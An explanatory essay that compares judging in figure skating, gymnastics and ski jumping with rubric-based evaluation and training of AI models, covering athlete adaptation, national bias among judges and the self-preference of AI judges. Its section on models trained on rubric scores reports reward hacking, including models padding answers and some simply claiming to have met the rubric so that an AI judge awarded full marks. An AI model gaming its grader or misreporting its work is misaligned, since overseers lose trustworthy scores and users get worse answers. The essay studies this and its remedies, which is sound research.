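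AI developers now write rubrics for tasks where no program can check the answer. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI tested models on 5,000 conversations about health. The criteria came from 262 physicians, who wrote a separate list for each conversation, more than 48,000 criteria in all. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe things that an answer should not do. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the points are then combined:

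Score = points for the criteria met ÷ total of all positive points

Suppose someone describes chest pain. The rubric might give 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking when the pain began and 4 for using plain language, and subtract 8 for recommending a risky drug. An answer that advises emergency care in plain language but also recommends the drug earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 percent.

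HealthBench's scoring resembles a gymnastics judge's list of faults more than a skating score, because it has no base value and a hard question is worth no more than an easy one. In sport, one group describes the performance and another grades it. HealthBench's AI judge both reads the answer and marks it, using criteria that physicians set in advance. There is no technical panel to correct the judge if it misunderstands the answer.

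To test the AI judge, OpenAI compared its decisions with physicians' decisions on a subset of the criteria. The judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, and it did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. That is reassuring, but physicians often disagreed even on these narrow questions, so matching them is a loose standard. The benchmark did separate models clearly, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 60 percent and the older GPT-4o scoring 32 percent.

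Rubrics can also be used to train a model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a good reference answer to each question and had it write a list of criteria, labeling each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An AI judge then used the list to score a small model's answers during reinforcement learning, in place of a reward model built from raters' choices.

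They tried two ways of combining the criteria. In one, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula with fixed weights added up the points, much as in sport. In the other, the judge saw the whole list and gave a single overall score, like a 6.0 judge with a checklist. The second method generally worked better, probably because fixed weights don't account for how a fault that is trivial in one answer can ruin another.

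On questions from HealthBench, the best rubric method beat training with a judge who had no rubric and simply rated each answer on a scale. The improvement was more than a quarter in relative terms. Rubrics also helped weaker AI judges most, bringing them closer to human preferences. These results have an obvious limitation, because HealthBench itself uses rubrics. Training a model to satisfy one list of medical criteria could teach it what such lists tend to contain as well as how to give better advice. (Athletes learn to exploit their rubrics in much the same way.)

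### When the author could not do the task

A rubric moves much of the skill from the grader to the rubric's author. A grader needs little medical knowledge to see whether an answer recommends emergency care, but the author had to know that it should. This raises the question of how much the author needs to be able to do.

HealthBench suggests that people can set a standard higher than they could reach themselves. OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers, sometimes starting from a model's. Physicians improved the answers of models from 2024, but their changes to the answers of newer models, released in April 2025, did not raise the scores. They could still say what a good answer should contain, although they could not write one that scored higher. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because physicians rarely write long chat replies and a longer reply can meet more criteria.

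Those physicians could all have answered the questions competently. *Rubrics as Rewards* tested a case closer to real ignorance by having the language model write criteria without a reference answer. Models trained with those rubrics did worse. A rubric writer who has not seen a good answer can still ask for clear explanations and sensible caveats, but is more likely to miss the fact the answer depends on.

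When somebody has already done a hard task, a developer can ask them what good work looks like. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on reproducing 20 machine learning papers from scratch, using rubrics developed with the papers' own authors. The rubrics divided the work into 8,316 parts that a judge could mark separately. A gymnastics federation can likewise consult people who have done a cross on the rings, but a developer has nobody like that to consult about work without precedent.

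The formula for combining points also matters. A rubric author who can't tell whether a proof's main step is valid may write ten criteria about definitions, notation and references and only one about that step. If the rubric simply adds up the points, a fatally flawed proof could score 90 percent. Sports have ways to prevent this. A gymnast gets no credit for an element that goes too far wrong, and a diver who receives a zero gets nothing for even the hardest dive. An AI rubric could likewise give points only if the proof is correct. This would keep good presentation from making up for a fatal error, but only if a person or a test can detect the error.

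### Why skating has a rubric and music often does not

There are respectable ways to judge a performance without a rubric. Lom interviewed 33 skating insiders and 63 musicians and watched officials at work in both fields. Both fields have had judging scandals, and officials in both have to weigh technique against artistry, but they judge very differently.

Some music competitions use numbers, some take yes-or-no votes, and in others the judges talk until they agree. The discussions that Lom observed lasted between two and 30 minutes. At one organ competition, the judges argued about whether technique or artistry should decide the result, and gave first place to the more artistic player. Most of the musicians judging had no training as judges. In skating, by contrast, an instructor at a seminar for technical officials told the trainees, "If it's not in writing, don't say it." A candidate who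 awards a +2 in the judges' exam has to point to the rule that justifies it.

Lom traces the difference to how the two fields are organized. Results at one skating competition decide who may enter the next, so marks need to mean the same thing everywhere. A single federation, the ISU, can impose that standard, and it answers to the International Olympic Committee. After a French judge admitted in 2002 that her national federation had pressured her to favor a Russian pair, the Committee told the ISU to find a better way of measuring skaters or leave the Games, according to an official who helped design the new system. Music competitions are mostly independent of one another, and no higher body can give them such an order. One of them, the Sydney International Piano Competition, replaced numbers with yes-or-no votes for its 1981 contest.

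Lom draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who distinguished objectivity based on agreement among experts from objectivity based on strict obedience to rules. Fields tend to adopt rules when outsiders distrust the experts. A detailed rubric can therefore spread because it looks fair, whether or not it makes judgments more accurate. Lom concludes that skating's reform also devalued artistry, which is harder to put into written criteria. Her evidence covers only two fields, and most of the interviews date from 2006 to 2010, so it explains skating's choice better than it predicts what other fields will do.

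Large-scale AI evaluation is closer to judging skating than to judging a music competition. Developers need thousands of raters who never meet, along with AI judges, to apply the same standard, and they want to compare scores across models. Those are good reasons to use a rubric, but they concern consistency and public trust more than accuracy. A few specialists deciding whether one surprising research result is correct are more like a music jury. They can question each other's reasons and consider a flaw that nobody thought to put in a rubric.

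## What happens when performers train to the rubric?

Athletes and coaches study a published rubric as closely as judges do. Before the season starts, a skating coach can look up the base value of every jump, estimate how often the skater will land each one, and choose the program with the highest expected score. This choice matters a lot, because *Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026) found that base values made up over 90 percent of the average score for elements in ten seasons of international results. Any rule that adds points to an element therefore changes what skaters perform, sometimes in ways the rule-makers did not intend.

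### The second-half jump bonus

Until 2018, the ISU multiplied the base value of every jump in the second half of a program by 1.1. A triple Axel, then worth 8.5 points, earned 9.35 after the midpoint. The official purpose was broader than rewarding the added difficulty of jumping on tired legs. A Canadian rule proposal, copied to the forum thread *2018-2019 Season*, describes the bonus as credit for "even distribution of difficulties in the program."

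The women's free skate had seven jumping passes, each a single jump or a combination, so a program with evenly spread jumps would have had three or four passes in the second half. In *Balancing act*, the journalist Hersh counted the second-half passes at the 2018 Olympics. Of the top ten women, six did four, three did five, and Alina Zagitova, a 15-year-old Russian, did all seven.

DW's *Zagitova gold restores Russian Olympic pride* (2018) reports that Zagitova and her teammate Evgenia Medvedeva each scored 156.65 points in the free skate. Zagitova won the title by her 1.31-point lead from the short program. According to Figure Skaters Online's *Olympic Winter Games*, her free skate had a base value 3.68 points higher than Medvedeva's, while Medvedeva had the higher component scores. Only part of the difference in base value came from the timing of the jumps. Zagitova had two more late jumping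 passes than Medvedeva, and at about 6 or 7 points a pass, the extra bonus was worth roughly 1.3 points, which may have decided the title.

Zagitova broke no rule, and landing every jump in the second half of her program was a considerable athletic feat. Milwaukee Public Media (2018) also notes that she used the first half to show her artistry. Still, a program with no jumps in its first half does not distribute difficulty evenly. Three of the top ten women at that season's Russian championships skated such a program.

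From the 2018/19 season, the ISU limited the bonus to the last jumping pass of the short program and the last three of the free skate, provided they came in the second half. IFS Magazine's *New Season New Rules* suggested calling this the "Zagitova Rule." Suppose each of a skater's seven free skate passes is worth 7 points. Under the old rule, doing all seven late added 4.9 points and doing four late added 2.8. Under the new rule, both programs gain 2.1 points, so skaters gain nothing by delaying more than three passes.

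The change created extra work and expense for people who had trained to the old rule. Canada had proposed a looser limit of two passes in the short program and four in the free skate, and many choreographers had planned for that. The coach Tom Zakrajsek supported the restriction but told Hersh that his skaters now had to alter finished programs and that parents had to pay for the travel.

### Limits on quadruple jumps

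The ISU also tried to reduce the dominance of quadruple jumps. At the 2018 Olympics, six quadruple jumps accounted for 72.41 of the 115.11 base-value points in Nathan Chen's free skate. The ISU lowered the values of these jumps, including a 14 percent cut for the quadruple Lutz, and allowed skaters to repeat only one type of quadruple jump instead of two.

The limit on repetition made variety more valuable but did not prevent a program full of quadruple jumps. There are six types of quadruple jump, so a skater who could do them all could fill the seven jumping passes in a free skate by repeating one. Ilia Malinin of the United States learned all six and landed seven quadruple jumps cleanly at the Grand Prix Final in December 2025, Hersh reports in *Figure skating officials weigh major changes in rules, schedule*. For the 2026–27 season, the ISU cut the free skate to six jump elements and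 added a choreographic spin, according to Slater (2026) in *ISU Congress 2026*.

### When a flawed hard jump beats a clean easy one

Each step in a jump's grade of execution is worth 10 percent of its base value:

Points = base value × (1 + grade / 10)

With the base values from 2018, this gives:

| Jump | Base value | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Axel, acceptable | 3.3 | 0 | 3.30 |
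| Double Axel, outstanding | 3.3 | +5 | 4.95 |
| Triple Axel, poor landing | 8.0 | −3 | 5.60 |
| Quadruple Salchow, fall | 9.7 | −5 | 3.85, after a one-point deduction |

A triple Axel with a poor landing scores more than the best possible double Axel. A quadruple Salchow with a fall scores less than an outstanding double Axel but more than an ordinary one. But the ISU's vice-president for figure skating told Hersh that judges should subtract the five grades for a fall from the grade the jump would otherwise have earned. A good quadruple Salchow that ends in a fall might then get a grade of −3, which would leave it with 5.79 points after the fall deduction, more than any double Axel can score.

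Gymnastics has a similar trade-off. A gymnast who replaces a B element with an E gains 0.3 points. A small error on the new element still leaves him 0.2 points ahead of a clean B, and a medium error cancels the gain.

Giving points for flawed attempts can produce results that look absurd, but giving none would discourage athletes from trying anything hard. A federation can instead adjust how much risk is worthwhile. For example, a skater who always lands a clean triple Axel for 8 points might think of replacing it with a quadruple Salchow. With the values in the table, the quadruple jump scores higher on average if she lands it cleanly at least 71 percent of the time. In early 2026 the ISU was considering giving a jump with a fall only 20 percent of its base value, which would raise that threshold to at least 78 percent.

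### Gymnastics after the perfect 10

Before 2006, leading gymnasts' difficulty scores hardly differed, and no routine could score more than 10. FIG then made the difficulty score open-ended. *Trends in E and D scores and their influence on final results* (2013) examined the men's results at European championships from 2005 to 2011. Difficulty scores differed more under the new rules, increasingly so toward 2011. Execution scores fell over the same period, in absolute terms and relative to difficulty.

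American Gymnast's *a fascinating look at scoring trends* lists the highest execution scores in world and Olympic finals. In 2006 the Chinese gymnast Cheng Fei received 9.5 for a vault. A few years later, the site's readers were used to seeing 8.9 for a flawless routine. The deductions had risen from 0.5 to 1.1, though a vault is much shorter than a routine on other apparatus, so it offers fewer chances for error.

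Harder routines probably contain more faults, but judges may also have become stricter, a possibility that *Trends in E and D scores* raises and leaves open. The rubric was also not the only reason routines became harder. *Preparatory Strength Benchmarks for “Inverted Cross” on Rings*, which describes rising difficulty and declining execution over 20 years, also mentions springier floors and better technique. A gymnast who learns a harder dismount has become more skilled, even if her landing is worse. Whether the sport has improved depends on how much people value a clean landing.

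### Models trained on rubric scores

In AI, this problem is called reward hacking. It occurs when training raises a model's score without improving its work, or while making the work worse. Researchers found that when they trained a language model against a reward model, the quality of its answers rose with the score for a while, then fell.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained small language models on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap AI judge to mark each answer against a rubric. Every 20 training steps, both the cheap judge and a stronger one marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score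 fell by more than 21 points between its peak and step 600.

A judge that was merely stricter would have lowered both scores, so strictness alone cannot explain why one fell while the other rose. Yang and colleagues suspect that generic criteria were part of the cause. A model can earn points for being "well-organized" on thousands of questions by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains.

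*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of reward hacking. The judge can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can omit something important. To study the first, the researchers trained models with either a weak or a strong AI judge, then had three leading AI models check the criteria that the trained model had newly earned credit for meeting. With the weak judge, the share of these credits that all three rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent.

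The judges made fairly ordinary mistakes, such as giving full credit to answers that met only one of two requirements or that discussed the right topic without making the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistakes occurred in similar proportions.

Better judging did not make up for what the rubric left out. The three checking models also compared a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by almost three. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the checking models with human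 experts only on individual criteria, so people might have preferred the trained model more often.

A plausible explanation is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent to checking whether claims were true or penalizing what an answer should avoid. In gymnastics, by contrast, one panel credits the difficulty of what a routine includes, and seven execution judges look only for faults.

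*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger decline in performance on medical consultations. Training raised the score for covering the expected content by five points, but the score for appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. The trained model also wrote four times as much. The decline appeared only on criteria that the researchers had held out of training. In dialogue and writing, however, both AI judges preferred the trained model, so training on rubrics does not always make answers worse.

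Some models simply claimed to have met the rubric, and *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that an AI judge could give such answers high scores. Late in one training run, all eight of the model's answers received full marks on 41 percent of the questions. On those questions, the scores no longer separated better answers from worse ones. Gymnastics had the same problem with its difficulty scores before 2006.

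### What reduces the exploitation

Training with a stronger judge reduces the loss of quality. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. But strong judges are expensive. The judge Yang and colleagues used for testing cost at least 20 times as much as their training judge, so they used it only occasionally.

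They also tried a remedy that needed fewer resources, which was to drop a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step so that the model could not rely on any one of them. All the answers to a question were still scored on the same criteria, which kept their scores comparable. Late in training on the science questions, this raised the average score given by the stronger judge from 50.4 to 57.4 percent. But the ordinary training run had peaked at 67.5 percent, so stopping it at that point would have helped more.

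It is hard to know when to stop training because the training score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two narrows as the model learns the rubric. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through, within 100 steps of when the three checkers' scores peaked.

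Other remedies change what earns credit. *OPD Before RL* had an AI judge regrade suspicious answers and quote the text that met each criterion. An answer lost the points for a criterion if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training begins. Developers can also penalize specific tricks, but only after someone has noticed them.

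Researchers proposed in 2025 to revise the rubric during training by comparing the model's answers and adding criteria for faults that the rubric's writers had not anticipated. This is the closest equivalent to a federation's rule changes. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend such revision as a next step but did not test it, so their results do not show whether it can keep up with a model that is learning to exploit the rubric.

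### Four years or a few hundred steps

FIG revises its rules on vault difficulty after every Summer Olympics, but *New Regression Models to Evaluate the Relationship between Biomechanics of Gymnastic Vault* notes that they have still lagged behind the vaults gymnasts do. Skating's major scoring changes in 2018 and 2022 also followed Olympic Games. According to Anything GOE's *Athletes and Coaches Want a Say on Big Changes from the ISU*, federations agreed in 2024 to remove a jump from the free skate but waited until after the 2026 Games to apply the change. The ISU's council can now amend the rules without a vote of the full congress, which should make changes faster, but Slater reports that the council plans no major ones before 2030.

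Federations can revise their rules slowly because athletes adapt slowly too. A new jump takes months or years to learn, and rivals, officials and spectators can all see when a program packs its jumps into the second half. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge's scores began to fall after 200 to 240 training steps, which usually take hours or days for small models. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training went through 12,519 questions five times and scored several answers each time. That is more than 62,000 rounds of scoring, and no coach can try that many versions of a routine. An annual review of an AI rubric would come long after the model had learned to exploit the rubric's flaws.

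### Telling wanted adaptation from unwanted

A rubric exists partly so that performers will train to it. A gymnast who straightens his knees to avoid a deduction has done what FIG intended. Similarly, if a rubric gives points for asking when a patient's chest pain began, a medical model that learns to ask has done what the rubric's designers intended.

One way to identify unwanted adaptation is to describe the strategy to the people who wrote the rubric and ask whether they would still give it points. The jump bonus is a fairly easy case because its written purpose is an "even distribution," which allows for doing four of seven passes late but not all seven. The growth of difficulty in gymnastics is harder to classify, because FIG wanted difficulty to separate gymnasts but may not have wanted execution to suffer.

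AI developers can also check whether an improvement holds up with different judges or criteria. If a model has learned to give better medical advice, doctors who have never seen the rubric should notice, and so should a judge using criteria held out of training. If it has only learned to add disclaimers, they should see no improvement, and the answers may have become longer or less accurate.

This check depends on having an evaluator who recognizes good work without the rubric. The experiments could use stronger AI models as evaluators because the models in training were small. A company training its most capable model has no stronger model to use, and when the work is beyond its human experts, their held-out criteria may miss the same flaws the rubric misses. The company could still compare the model's advice with later outcomes, such as whether a proposed experiment worked, but those outcomes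 may not be known until long after training ends.

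## What biases do judges show, and which corrections have worked?

A rubric cannot make a contest fair if a judge wants a particular athlete to win. In judged sports, researchers have mostly studied judges' bias toward athletes from their own country, partly because the nationalities of judges and athletes are usually on record. Braeunig (2025), in *National bias in international sports judging*, reviewed 68 publications relevant to this bias. Judges also make errors unrelated to loyalty, such as scoring later performers more generously, and so do the people and models that rate AI.

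### The vote trade in Salt Lake City

In the pairs skating event at the 2002 Winter Olympics, five of the nine judges ranked a Russian pair first, though most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said that her national federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in return for a vote for a French couple in the ice dance. She later retracted this claim. The International Olympic Committee awarded the Canadians a second gold medal.

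Zitzewitz (2012) explains in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* that five votes were enough because the old 6.0 system worked by majority. A pair that five of nine judges ranked first won even if the other four ranked it last. This protected skaters from one or two biased judges but gave complete control to any five who agreed in advance. The alleged bloc consisted of the judges from France, Russia, China, Poland and Ukraine. A warning had come four years earlier, when a judge taped Yuri Balkov of Ukraine announcing how he planned to rank the skaters at the 1998 Olympics.

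Before introducing its new points system, the ISU responded to the scandal with other changes for the 2002–03 season. It enlarged the panels at major championships from nine judges to 14, began dropping some judges' marks at random, and stopped disclosing which judge had given which mark. It argued that anonymity would undermine deals, because a judge could break a promised vote without the other side finding out.

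Critics replied that anonymity also protected biased judges from outside scrutiny. The U.S. federation agreed and kept publishing each judge's marks at its own competitions. The random selection also affected medals at the 2006 World Championships, where the silver and bronze medalists in pairs would have changed places if every judge's marks had counted.

### How much judges favor their compatriots

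Zitzewitz (2006) measured national bias before the reforms by comparing the marks that different judges gave the same performance. As Zitzewitz recalls in the later paper, skating judges marked skaters from their own countries 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did, a difference known as the compatriot premium. The standard deviation here is the typical disagreement among judges about one performance. It was about 0.35 points on a scale where a judge's two marks could total at most 12, so the premium came to roughly 0.16 points.

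That bias was small compared with the differences between skaters, but a statistician could detect it after about 20 performances. Random disagreement partly averages out over that many performances, so a steady bias of this size is about 0.45 × √20 ≈ 2 times the remaining uncertainty, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The other judges on the panel also reacted, but differently in the two sports. In ski jumping, the compatriot gave a higher mark but the other four judges gave slightly lower ones, leaving the jumper no better off, according to *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014). In skating, the other judges raised their marks too. Each added only about a third as much as the compatriot, but a nine-judge panel had eight of them. If the compatriot added three units, the others together added eight, or 73 percent of the skater's total advantage. Zitzewitz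 takes this as evidence of vote trading.

In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski studied seven later seasons of ski jumping, starting in 2010–11. They report that judges again favored their compatriots, and that judges from more corrupt countries did so more. According to the abstract quoted in *Ski Jumping Judging Bias* (2022), the other judges did not mark jumpers who had a compatriot on the panel significantly differently, so they no longer seemed to cancel the advantage.

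The evidence that skating judges trade favors has also weakened. Liu and Shen examined ten recent seasons of results for extra marks that judges appeared to give skaters from another panel member's country. This apparent bonus shrank by half after they accounted for factors such as a skater's earlier placements and choreographer. It was no longer statistically significant for the total score, though a smaller effect remained on the component marks. Federations may be keener to send a judge when they expect their skater to do well, and that skater's good marks can then look like favors from the panel.

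Zitzewitz also found that the international ski federation, which picked ski jumping judges for events like the Olympics, tended to pick the least biased, while the national federations that picked skating judges tended to pick the most biased. Judges seem to have adjusted to these incentives. In lesser competitions, where their scoring could affect their chances of being picked for the Olympics, ski jumping judges showed less national bias and skating judges showed more.

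This is the main evidence from sport for selecting judges centrally. It is suggestive, but it compares only two sports, which also differ in their rules, their panels and how much of the result depends on the judges. Neither sport switched from one method to the other, so nobody could measure how the same judges would have responded to the change.

### What happened when marks became anonymous

Once the ISU hid the judges' names, outsiders could no longer compare a judge's marks with those of colleagues. Zitzewitz instead compared each skater's scores with and without a compatriot on the panel:

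score = b × (1 if a compatriot is on the panel, otherwise 0) + skater's usual level + level of the round + error

Here *b* is the whole benefit of having a compatriot judge, including any favors from the rest of the panel. The method assumes that skaters do not perform better when a compatriot is judging. Zitzewitz checked this using base values under the later points system, which do not depend on the judges' marks. The base values did not rise when a compatriot was on the panel.

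He compared 2,976 performances from before the scandal with 3,678 from the first two seasons of anonymity, all under the 6.0 system. The benefit of having a compatriot judge rose by about 20 percent. This increase was not statistically significant, so it does not prove that anonymity made judges more biased. But there was no sign of the improvement the ISU wanted, even though larger panels should have diluted each judge's influence. The larger panels also raised the share of skaters with a compatriot judge from 53 to 69 percent.

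Vote trading seems to have continued under the points system. Skaters gained 0.390 points from having a judge from their own country on the panel, and 0.094 points from having one on the panel of a different discipline at the same event. An ice dance judge does not score the pairs, so the second gain cannot come from a shared national taste, but it could come from a trade between judges.

The ISU ended judges' anonymity after the 2015–16 season. Other studies disagree on whether publishing marks reduces national bias. Braeunig cites one of ski jumping that found it did, and one of skating that found no effect but did not allow for some judges being more lenient than others. The ski jumping researchers estimated the bias at 0.3 style points or more, enough to change almost 20 percent of final rankings, according to Amsterdam Business School's *Do preferences rather than performance decide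 who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022).

All these studies measure disagreement between judges, and none can establish which judge was right. A judge who scores an athlete from their own country higher than the rest of the panel does may be correcting an unfair view that the others share.

### Separating strategy from taste

A judge may also favor a compatriot without intending to. Judges and skaters from the same country often share ideas about style. A judge who has watched a skater all season has a better idea of what that skater can do, and cautious judges may give lower marks to skaters they are less sure about.

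Liu and Shen looked for patterns that these innocent causes would not produce. Their data contain 206,983 pairings of a judge with a performance, covering 620 judges at 172 competitions between 2016 and 2026. On average, a judge scored compatriots higher than the rest of the panel did, by 1.73 percent of the scale. On a 130-point scale, that would raise the judge's own total by about 2.2 points.

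Judges favored compatriots most where scoring allowed the most discretion. The premium they gave compatriots was about twice as large in ice dance as in the men's and women's events. It was also larger for step sequences than for jumps and spins, and usually larger for composition than for skating skills. A more precise rubric may therefore reduce favoritism, though comparing parts of the score does not test this directly.

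Liu and Shen used skaters' starting order to separate strategy from taste. At some competitions, mostly junior ones, a random draw decides the order for the short program. The draw cannot change a judge's taste, but it changes what the judge knows when scoring a compatriot. If she skates last, the judge has seen the others and can estimate whether a few extra points would improve her place, but if she skates first, the judge cannot tell how much help she will need.

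The premium judges gave a compatriot was 1.99 percent of the scale when the compatriot skated first and 1.29 percent when the compatriot skated last, with an average of 1.64. If taste and familiarity have the same effect throughout an event, they can explain at most 1.29 of that average, leaving 0.35, or about a fifth, to be explained by something else. Strategy could explain more than a fifth, because some of the premium for the last skater may also be strategic.

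One weakness in the argument is that familiarity alone could produce a larger premium for early starters. Early in an event, judges have seen few performances to compare a skater with, so they may rely more on what they already know about her.

Judges also marked down their compatriots' close rivals, which is harder to explain innocently. Liu and Shen counted skaters as close rivals if they started within three places of each other. In the free skate and free dance, where the leaders skate last, the penalty averaged 0.20 percent of the scale. It was 0.26 percent if the compatriot had already skated and was still in contention, but there was none if the compatriot had already fallen out of contention. A general dislike of foreign styles would not depend on the standings.

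One judge's penalty on a rival is only about an eighth as large as the premium for a compatriot. But a skater can have at most one compatriot judge on the panel and may face several judges from her rivals' countries. Three or four of them together can take away 36 to 48 percent of what a compatriot judge adds.

Gymnastics judges do not seem to penalize their compatriots' rivals. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, found no significant penalty in any of six disciplines. However, they identified rivals by the final ranking, which the marks themselves help to determine, so the lack of a penalty may come from the method as well as the sport. Judges in men's artistic gymnastics favored compatriots by 0.43 times the normal judging error. For the best finalists, the bias rose to 0.68 times that error, or 0.06 to 0.15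 points, roughly the deduction for one small error. The study detected no favoritism in acrobatics or trampoline.

### Suspensions, reviews and keeping compatriots off the panel

Skating judges give extra marks to skaters from their own country, but this bias has shrunk. Liu and Shen estimate it at 2.43 percent of the scale in the two seasons to 2018, 1.92 percent in the next two, and 1.44 percent from 2021–22 onward.

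The first fall followed the 2018 Olympics. BuzzFeed News reported that the ISU suspended two Chinese judges for national bias at those Games, Chen Weiguang for two years and Huang Feng for one. The ISU also required the commission that reviews judges' marks to report suspected national bias at every competition. The second fall came when the ISU told the commission to make more detailed comparisons and, at around the same time, suspended another judge for a year.

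The timing suggests that sanctions and reviews helped, but this was not a controlled test. In 2018 the ISU also widened the range of element grades from −3 to +3 to −5 to +5, which could have changed how large a given bias appears. The wider range cannot be the whole explanation, because the scale for component marks stayed the same and the premium on those marks also fell, from about 2.7 percent to 2.0 percent. The suspensions and reviews began almost together, so we cannot tell from the data which mattered more.

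Judges' premium for compatriots fell from 1.75 percent of the scale in the four seasons to 2022 to 1.39 percent in the four seasons after that, but their penalty on rivals did not fall. In the second part of competitions, they marked down rivals who skated before their compatriot by 0.22 percent in the earlier period and 0.23 percent in the later one. Judges may have reduced only the form of bias that reviewers were looking for, much as skaters adapt to what a rubric rewards. Liu and Shen recommend that the ISU extend its monitoring to the penalty. Even the smaller premium can matter in an event as close as the 2026 Olympic ice dance.

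A simpler correction is to keep judges from scoring athletes from their own country. FIG tries to do this in the finals on each gymnastics apparatus, and in Heiniger and Mercier's data only 4 of 740 performances in those finals had a mark from a compatriot. In the all-around finals, which need more judges, 330 of 1,990 performances did. Leaving out those marks would have changed the ranking in 42 percent of the all-around finals, but the medalists in only one.

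Using only judges from countries with no athlete in the event works without changing anyone's motives, but it requires enough good judges from those countries. At the Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU) keeps officials from the leading skaters' countries off the technical panel but not off the judging panel. In *Conflicts of Interest*, the ISU tells officials to avoid even the appearance of a conflict and to report any doubt, but sharing a skater's nationality does not in itself disqualify a judge. Another remedy, dropping extreme marks, seems to have made judges in freeski halfpipe less biased, according to *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026), which analyzed 29,383 marks.

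### Favoritism without a country

AI judges may favor their own answers, much as a sports judge may favor athletes from their own country. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared AI judges' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave its own about 25 percent higher. The researchers had too little data to be sure that this was favoritism, and both models are long out of date.

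A model may also prefer its own answer because it is better. Liu and Shen faced the same difficulty with judges who know their compatriots well. In 2025 Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues addressed it by using mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with verifiable answers. Stronger models were often right to prefer their own answers. But models also often preferred their own answers when those answers were wrong, and stronger models did this more. Having the judge reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this tendency.

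Using an AI judge from a different developer, the equivalent of a sports judge from a neutral country, helps less than it might seem to. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so models from different companies can share blind spots. A panel of such judges could agree on a wrong answer even if none of them favored itself.

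HealthBench shows how such ties can arise, since OpenAI designed the test and used its own GPT-4.1 to mark other OpenAI models. GPT-4.1's overall agreement with physicians does not rule out slight favoritism toward those models. Researchers could test for it by having physicians mark answers from several developers' models without knowing the source, then checking whether GPT-4.1's errors favor OpenAI's models.

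### The order of performances and answers

Some biases help or harm a performer by accident. Zitzewitz cites a 2006 finding by Wändi Bruine de Bruin that skaters who drew a later start received higher scores. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that the order of appearance at a leading music competition also influenced musicians' scores and later careers.

Drawing lots for the starting order gives everyone the same chance of a good position and prevents officials from assigning the best positions to favorites. It doesn't make the individual marks more accurate, because the skater who draws the first start is still at a disadvantage. In the second part of a competition, skating abandons the random order and has the leaders go last, which makes the finish more exciting and may add to their lead.

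AI evaluators can do better because they can judge the same answers again in a different order. Zheng and colleagues showed AI judges pairs of similar answers in both possible orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24 percent. Claude-v1 usually preferred whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard, since order easily sways a judge with no strong preference between two answers. Current models may be more consistent.

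However consistent the judges are, an evaluator can correct for position bias by presenting every pair in both orders and counting a win only when the two verdicts agree. This doubles the number of comparisons and leaves more ties, but it keeps a simple preference for the first or second position from deciding a win. A human rater may remember the first comparison, so it is better to give the reversed pair to someone else.

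### Reputation and blinding

A skater's reputation can also raise their marks. In 2004 Findlay and Ste-Marie had 12 judges mark the short programs of 14 skaters, some of whom the judges knew by reputation. Skaters received higher technical marks from judges who knew them. The judges' knowledge of a skater made no significant difference to the elements they identified or the deductions they made, so reputation seems to have affected how they valued what they saw rather than what they noticed.

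Competition results alone cannot separate reputation from ability. In Liu and Shen's data, the same skaters scored higher, by 2.8 percent of the scale, when they had placed at an earlier World Championships than when they had not. Judges may have given them credit for their past success, but the skaters may also have improved.

Judges may give higher marks to athletes they have seen before, even when they don't remember having seen them. Braeunig describes experiments by Ste-Marie in which judges gave higher scores to gymnasts they had already seen. Some researchers therefore suggest keeping judges out of training sessions at the competition venue. Braeunig expects the effect to be limited in real competitions, partly because judges who do remember an athlete may correct for it.

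Blinding, or hiding a performer's identity from the evaluator, would prevent judges from using reputation at all. Sports can test it in experiments but can hardly adopt it, because a skating judge can see who is on the ice. The ISU's period of anonymity hid the judges' identities from the public, but the judges could still see who was skating, so it was not blinding in this sense.

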